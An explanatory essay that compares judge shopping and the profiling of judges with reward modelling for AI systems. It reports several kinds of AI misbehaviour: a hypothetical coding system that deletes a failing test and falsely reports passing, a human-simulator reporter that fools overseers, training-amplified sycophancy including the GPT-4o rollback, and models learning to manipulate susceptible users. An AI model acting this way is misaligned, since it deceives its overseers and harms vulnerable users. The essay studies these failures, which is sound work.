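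GPT-4o was consistent in the war-crimes experiment but disagreed with the judges, while the models in the sentencing study were consistent and agreed with them. So consistency alone is weak evidence that a model decides as judges do, and neither consistency nor agreement shows that its decisions are good. For example, a model that always gave one group harsher sentences would be perfectly consistent. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that a language model's size and release date had no significant effect on how fairly it judged cases, so we can't assume that larger or newer models will be fairer.

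### What an overseer approves of and what is true

Suppose an AI system that writes software deletes a failing test, then reports that its program passes every test. The overseer approves the work, but would have rejected it if they had known. A reward model that perfectly predicts the overseer's approval will give this broken program a high score.

Removing inconsistency doesn't help, because the overseer would make the same mistake every time, like the experts who judged corn by its length. A system that trains on these scores may learn to cause such mistakes deliberately. The AI system also has information about the deleted test that the overseer lacks, whereas in the bail court the judge had information that the model lacked.

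Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center analysed this problem in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning what an AI system knows but doesn't tell us. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a component meant to answer questions about the vault using what the AI knows, and train it on situations in which people can tell whether the diamond is still there.

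Two very different reporters would fit this training data. One translates the AI's knowledge into an answer. The other, which the report calls a human simulator, answers with what it predicts a person looking at the camera's pictures would believe. If the people who labelled the training data were right, the two reporters agree on every example in it. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is still there.

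A human simulator is an excellent model for predicting judgments. Better-informed labellers would be harder to fool, but training could then produce a simulator of those labellers, which would fail wherever they would be deceived. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, and construct a counterexample to each. Because they look for the worst case, their counterexamples show that good answers in training don't rule out a human simulator, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

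In 2025, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed using a model of the overseer's beliefs to interpret the overseer's feedback. The overseer's approval depends on what they think happened and how much they value each possible outcome. If developers know the beliefs, they may be able to work out the values.

For example, suppose that one report from the AI system leaves the overseer 90 percent sure that a program works, and the overseer scores it 0.9. Another report leaves the overseer 20 percent sure, and the score is 0.2. If w is the value of a working program and b the value of a broken one, then

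0.9w + 0.1b = 0.9

0.2w + 0.8b = 0.2

The only solution is w = 1 and b = 0. Developers who know a program is broken can now score it 0, even if its report would have persuaded the overseer that it worked. A reward model that only predicted approval would have scored it 0.9.

The result depends on correctly modelling the overseer's beliefs. If developers assume that the overseer knew a program was broken when approving it, they will conclude that the overseer likes broken programs. In a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest that developers may not need an exact account of the overseer's beliefs, and that the internal representations of large AI models might be rich enough to use instead.

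Even correct beliefs may leave the values undetermined. If every report leaves the overseer 90 percent sure that the program works, the feedback supplies only the equation 0.9w + 0.1b = 0.9, where w and b are the values the overseer places on a working and a broken program. This equation fits both an overseer who values only working programs (w = 1, b = 0) and one who doesn't care whether the program works (w = b = 0.9).

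## What happens when the party being judged has a model of the judge?

Litigants who can predict a judge's decisions can file where a favourable judge sits, hurry to file before that judge retires, settle when a court announces an unfavourable panel, or repeat arguments that have worked on the same judge before. Stiglitz notes that companies already market judgment prediction for such uses. One of them, Pre/Dicta, offers to help lawyers tailor their motions to the likelihood of success.

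A model can be useful for this purpose even if it hardly improves accuracy. In the earlier example of civil lawsuits, a judge one standard deviation more favourable than average raised a plaintiff's chance of winning from 25 to about 32 percent. Choosing that judge over an average one would add about $70,000 to the expected value of a $1 million claim.

### Choosing a judge in Waco

Until July 2022, every patent case filed in Waco, Texas, went to one federal judge, Alan Albright, who had encouraged patent owners to sue there. The Western District of Texas, which includes Waco, received 3 percent of the country's patent cases in 2018 and 24 percent in 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022). Albright alone handled 23 percent of the country's patent cases in 2021. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) attributes such concentrations to judges who give patent owners the leverage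 they want in settlement talks.

On 25 July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among twelve judges (Bloomberg Government, *West Texas Spreads Patent Case Duties, Curbing Judge Albright*, 2022). Albright still received nearly half of them over the next seven months, compared with an equal share of 8 percent (Goodwin 2023). Courts often send related lawsuits to the same judge, which may explain part of the excess. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn't Materialize* reports that the district's patent filings fell only from 82 a month to 64. A good chance of getting Albright may have been enough for many plaintiffs, or they may have had other reasons to sue there.

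Complaints about patent cases also led to a national policy. In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for random assignment across a whole district when a lawsuit seeks to block or compel government action. Other cases may still go to a division with a single judge, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). The policy therefore leaves out ordinary patent disputes between companies, which prompted the first complaints. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that the policy is only guidance, because federal law gives chief judges authority over assignment.

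The Northern District of Texas was still assigning cases by division in September 2026, so some plaintiffs could know their judge before filing, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. In their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they report that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservatives chose individual judges. They conclude from limited evidence that the 2024 policy has not worked, and they recommend nationwide random assignment for cases of national importance.

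Judge shopping also distorts the records used to model judges. Suppose strong claims win 50 percent of the time before most judges, weak claims win 20 percent, and one judge raises both rates by ten percentage points. If only plaintiffs with weak claims seek out this judge, they will win 30 percent of the time, and the most generous judge will look harsher than colleagues who hear strong claims and rule for plaintiffs 50 percent of the time.

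### France's ban on profiling judges

France tries to stop people from building the model. Article 33 of Law 2019-222, of March 2019, forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the aim or result of "evaluating, analyzing, comparing, or predicting" (Zambrano's translation) their professional practices, whether real or only attributed to them. Because the result alone is enough, someone could break the law without setting out to rate any judge. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

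The ban accompanied a plan to publish court decisions in bulk, generally with the judges' names. The explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, argued that this openness should not lead to profiling or ranking. A website called SupraLegem had already published statistics on how individual judges ruled in deportation cases. One of the people behind the site, writing as pommedeterresautee, recounts in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that a government mission warned of forum shopping and personal campaigns against judges.

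The Constitutional Council upheld the ban on 21 March 2019, in decision 2019-778 DC. It reasoned that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges, or to litigants choosing courts strategically in ways that would distort the justice system. It found that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not breach the right to a fair procedure that balances the parties' rights.

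Small samples are one reason to support the ban. As we saw, a judge's win rate over 40 cases has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points from luck alone. Readers of a public league table would mistake much of that luck for bias, and judges whose courts receive unusual cases would fare worst.

However, the ban may protect insiders more than judges. A lawyer who has appeared before the same court for twenty years already has a mental model of its judges, and a large firm can combine what many such lawyers know. Without the ban, a litigant who lacks those contacts could learn the same things from published decisions, so the Council's conclusion about balance between the parties seems doubtful. Naming judges also lets the public find disparities like those among US asylum judges and ask particular judges to explain them.

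Zambrano's study of child custody shows what research is still possible. He first separated the part of each judgment naming the judge from the part giving the outcome, then replaced the judges' names with dictionary words. He matched these pseudonyms to outcomes by file name, so real names and outcomes never appeared together.

This may not satisfy the law, despite what his description suggests, because he still used the names to sort rulings by judge and compare the judges' practices. He also published each judge's city, years of service and number of cases. Someone with access to the original judgments could probably use these details to identify at least some of the thirteen judges.

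### When should a court reveal its judges?

Stiglitz would let courts control the flow of information instead of punishing people who use it. He thinks a legal system can be too predictable or not predictable enough. Accurate forecasts help people obey the law and settle hopeless disputes. But if litigants always followed the forecasts, courts would receive fewer cases in which to reconsider old law. For example, a model would probably have predicted defeat for the families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American schools.

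His mildest proposal concerns when an appeal court announces which judges will hear a case. The federal appeal court in Washington, DC, does so about two months before oral argument, partly because it hoped that some parties would settle to avoid certain panels. Many other circuits give one or two weeks' notice, and three wait until the morning of the argument. The later the announcement, the less time lawyers have to tailor arguments or settle strategically, and a court can change the date without changing how judges work.

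A model can learn more about each judge from past cases when every judge writes a separate opinion than when opinions are unsigned. Unsigned opinions would matter most at the US Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear every case, so there is no panel to conceal. Courts could also stop publishing dissents, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does, which would hide how each judge voted. Stiglitz recognises that this would be a dramatic step for American courts and might change the decisions themselves.

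He has not tested how much any of these measures would reduce accuracy. Unsigned opinions may conceal less than he expects, because Chen and Ash's work suggests that judges' writing is recognisable. Unsigned opinions would also make it harder for the public to hold a judge responsible for a bad argument.

### When the judge is a language model

If a court used a publicly available language model to decide cases, lawyers could run the judge themselves instead of having to model it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) extend their April 2026 study of how much such a judge's decisions depend on the quality of the advocates. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups of various models acted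 as judges.

Each judge received the facts, the legal question and two opposing arguments by different advocates. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63 and 91 percent of the time.

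A good judge should respond to good arguments, so these figures don't prove a fault. The decisions can't be measured against a correct answer, and Suttle and Lillis did not test how much the same arguments would sway human judges. But when they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, between 11 and 58 percent of each judge's decisions changed. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was least affected by the quality of the advocates, but most affected by the swap, at 58 percent. It seems to have been hard to persuade mainly because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

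The model judges also disagreed with human readers about which arguments were good. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. (The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are a rough standard.)

Some AI judges had biases that a lawyer could exploit. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 59 percent of the time when Qwen3-8B judged in its reasoning mode, but only 43 percent when Gemini 3 Pro judged with a small reasoning budget. The number of arguments may partly reflect which model wrote them, so these figures don't prove that adding arguments works. But a lawyer could test twenty drafts on the same model that will judge the case and submit the one that wins most often.

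### How a small bias becomes a habit

Training an AI system on a reward model automates that search by making high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This can turn a slight preference among raters into something the system does almost every time.

Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits this by scoring the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Its predictions of the raters' choices are then accurate and perfectly calibrated.

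The trained system then maximises the score minus τ times the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.20/τ). The table shows how often the trained system would agree with the user.

| Strength of the penalty, τ | Agreed half the time before training | Agreed a tenth of the time before training |
|---|---|---|
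| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

With a weak penalty, the system gives an answer 98 percent of the time when only 55 percent of the raters' choices favoured it. Training makes the other answer rare because the system earns a lower score whenever it writes it. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 55 percent more precisely.

Training may also lead the system to give answers more flattering than any the raters saw. The reward model wasn't trained on such answers and may score them even higher, although a real rater might find them ridiculous.

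### Sycophancy in released systems

Raters seem to be biased towards sycophantic answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons that developers had used for training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted them more.

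OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the mechanism in the example, but OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

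In newer measurements, Suttle and Lillis first asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the model saw only the case and the argument. In the other, the argument came as a user's reply to the model's earlier decision. The table shows how often some of the models switched sides.

| Model | Argument alone | Argument as a reply to its decision |
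|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |

The argument was equally good in both versions, so its quality can't explain why the Claude models gave way so much more often in conversation. Suttle and Lillis blame sycophancy from training models to be helpful. That is the most natural explanation, though they did not compare the models before and after such training. The GPT models became more stubborn in conversation, so sycophancy of this kind isn't inevitable. (Newer models have since replaced all four.)

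### Treating susceptible users differently

A system can adapt to particular raters as well as to the average one. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations. Some users rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to go back to a drug. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

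In effect, these models learned to model individual raters without being given their names, because the conversation revealed who would approve of what. The problem would barely affect an average score. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and a system manipulates all of them and nobody else, it behaves badly in 2 percent of conversations. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

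The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the training used their feedback directly rather than a reward model fitted to many raters. But training on thumbs-up data from millions of real users would create the same kind of incentive if some users reward answers that harm them.

### Which court defences carry over?

Courts have developed several protections against parties who try to exploit a judge. Each has a possible counterpart in AI training, but researchers have tested only some of those counterparts.

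| Defence in court | Possible counterpart | Evidence in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Allot raters to answers by chance | Analogy only |
| Panels of judges | Combine several reward models | Tested, with partial success |
| Appeal | Let a second reviewer overrule the score | Tested in part, with mixed results |
| Giving reasons | Make a model judge reason before deciding | Tested indirectly, with mixed results |
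| Hearing both sides | Have two systems argue opposite answers | Tested on legal questions, with new problems |
| Withholding identity | Remove clues about the rater or user | Analogy only |

Random assignment works in court because judges differ and a party would otherwise choose among them. In Waco, even an imperfect version reduced one judge's share of the cases. An AI system in training usually faces a single reward model, so random assignment would have no choice to remove. Assigning raters at random would make their comparisons more representative, but the reward model would still learn any bias that most of them share.

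Combining reward models reduces the influence of any one model's mistakes, much as a panel reduces the influence of one eccentric judge. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that combining reward models made a system less likely to exploit those mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that this didn't eliminate the problem, because the reward models shared some errors. In the example above, five reward models trained on the same raters would all learn the gap of 0.20, so their average would also be 0.20.

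An appeal is useful only if the second court can reverse the first, and the same is true of a second check on a language model. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It later said it would treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a release. Williams and colleagues tried an automatic check, using another language model to remove problematic answers from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

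Written reasons give a higher court something to check, but reasoning did not reliably make the model judges less dependent on the advocate. A bigger reasoning budget usually reduced that dependence among the large commercial models that Suttle and Lillis tested, but increased it among the small ones. Occasionally a model also named a winner that contradicted the reasoning it had just written.

Suttle and Lillis argue that hearing both sides largely neutralises sycophancy, since there is no longer a single user to agree with. This is plausible, but differences in the advocates' skill could then sway the judge. An ordinary chatbot conversation has only one side, so developers would have to add an opponent.

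Withholding identity is the hardest defence to transfer from courts to chatbots. A court can withhold the judges' names until the morning of the argument because lawyers can write a brief without them. A chatbot needs the user's message to answer it, and a message about loneliness or addiction may reveal that the user is easy to influence, even if developers remove every name.
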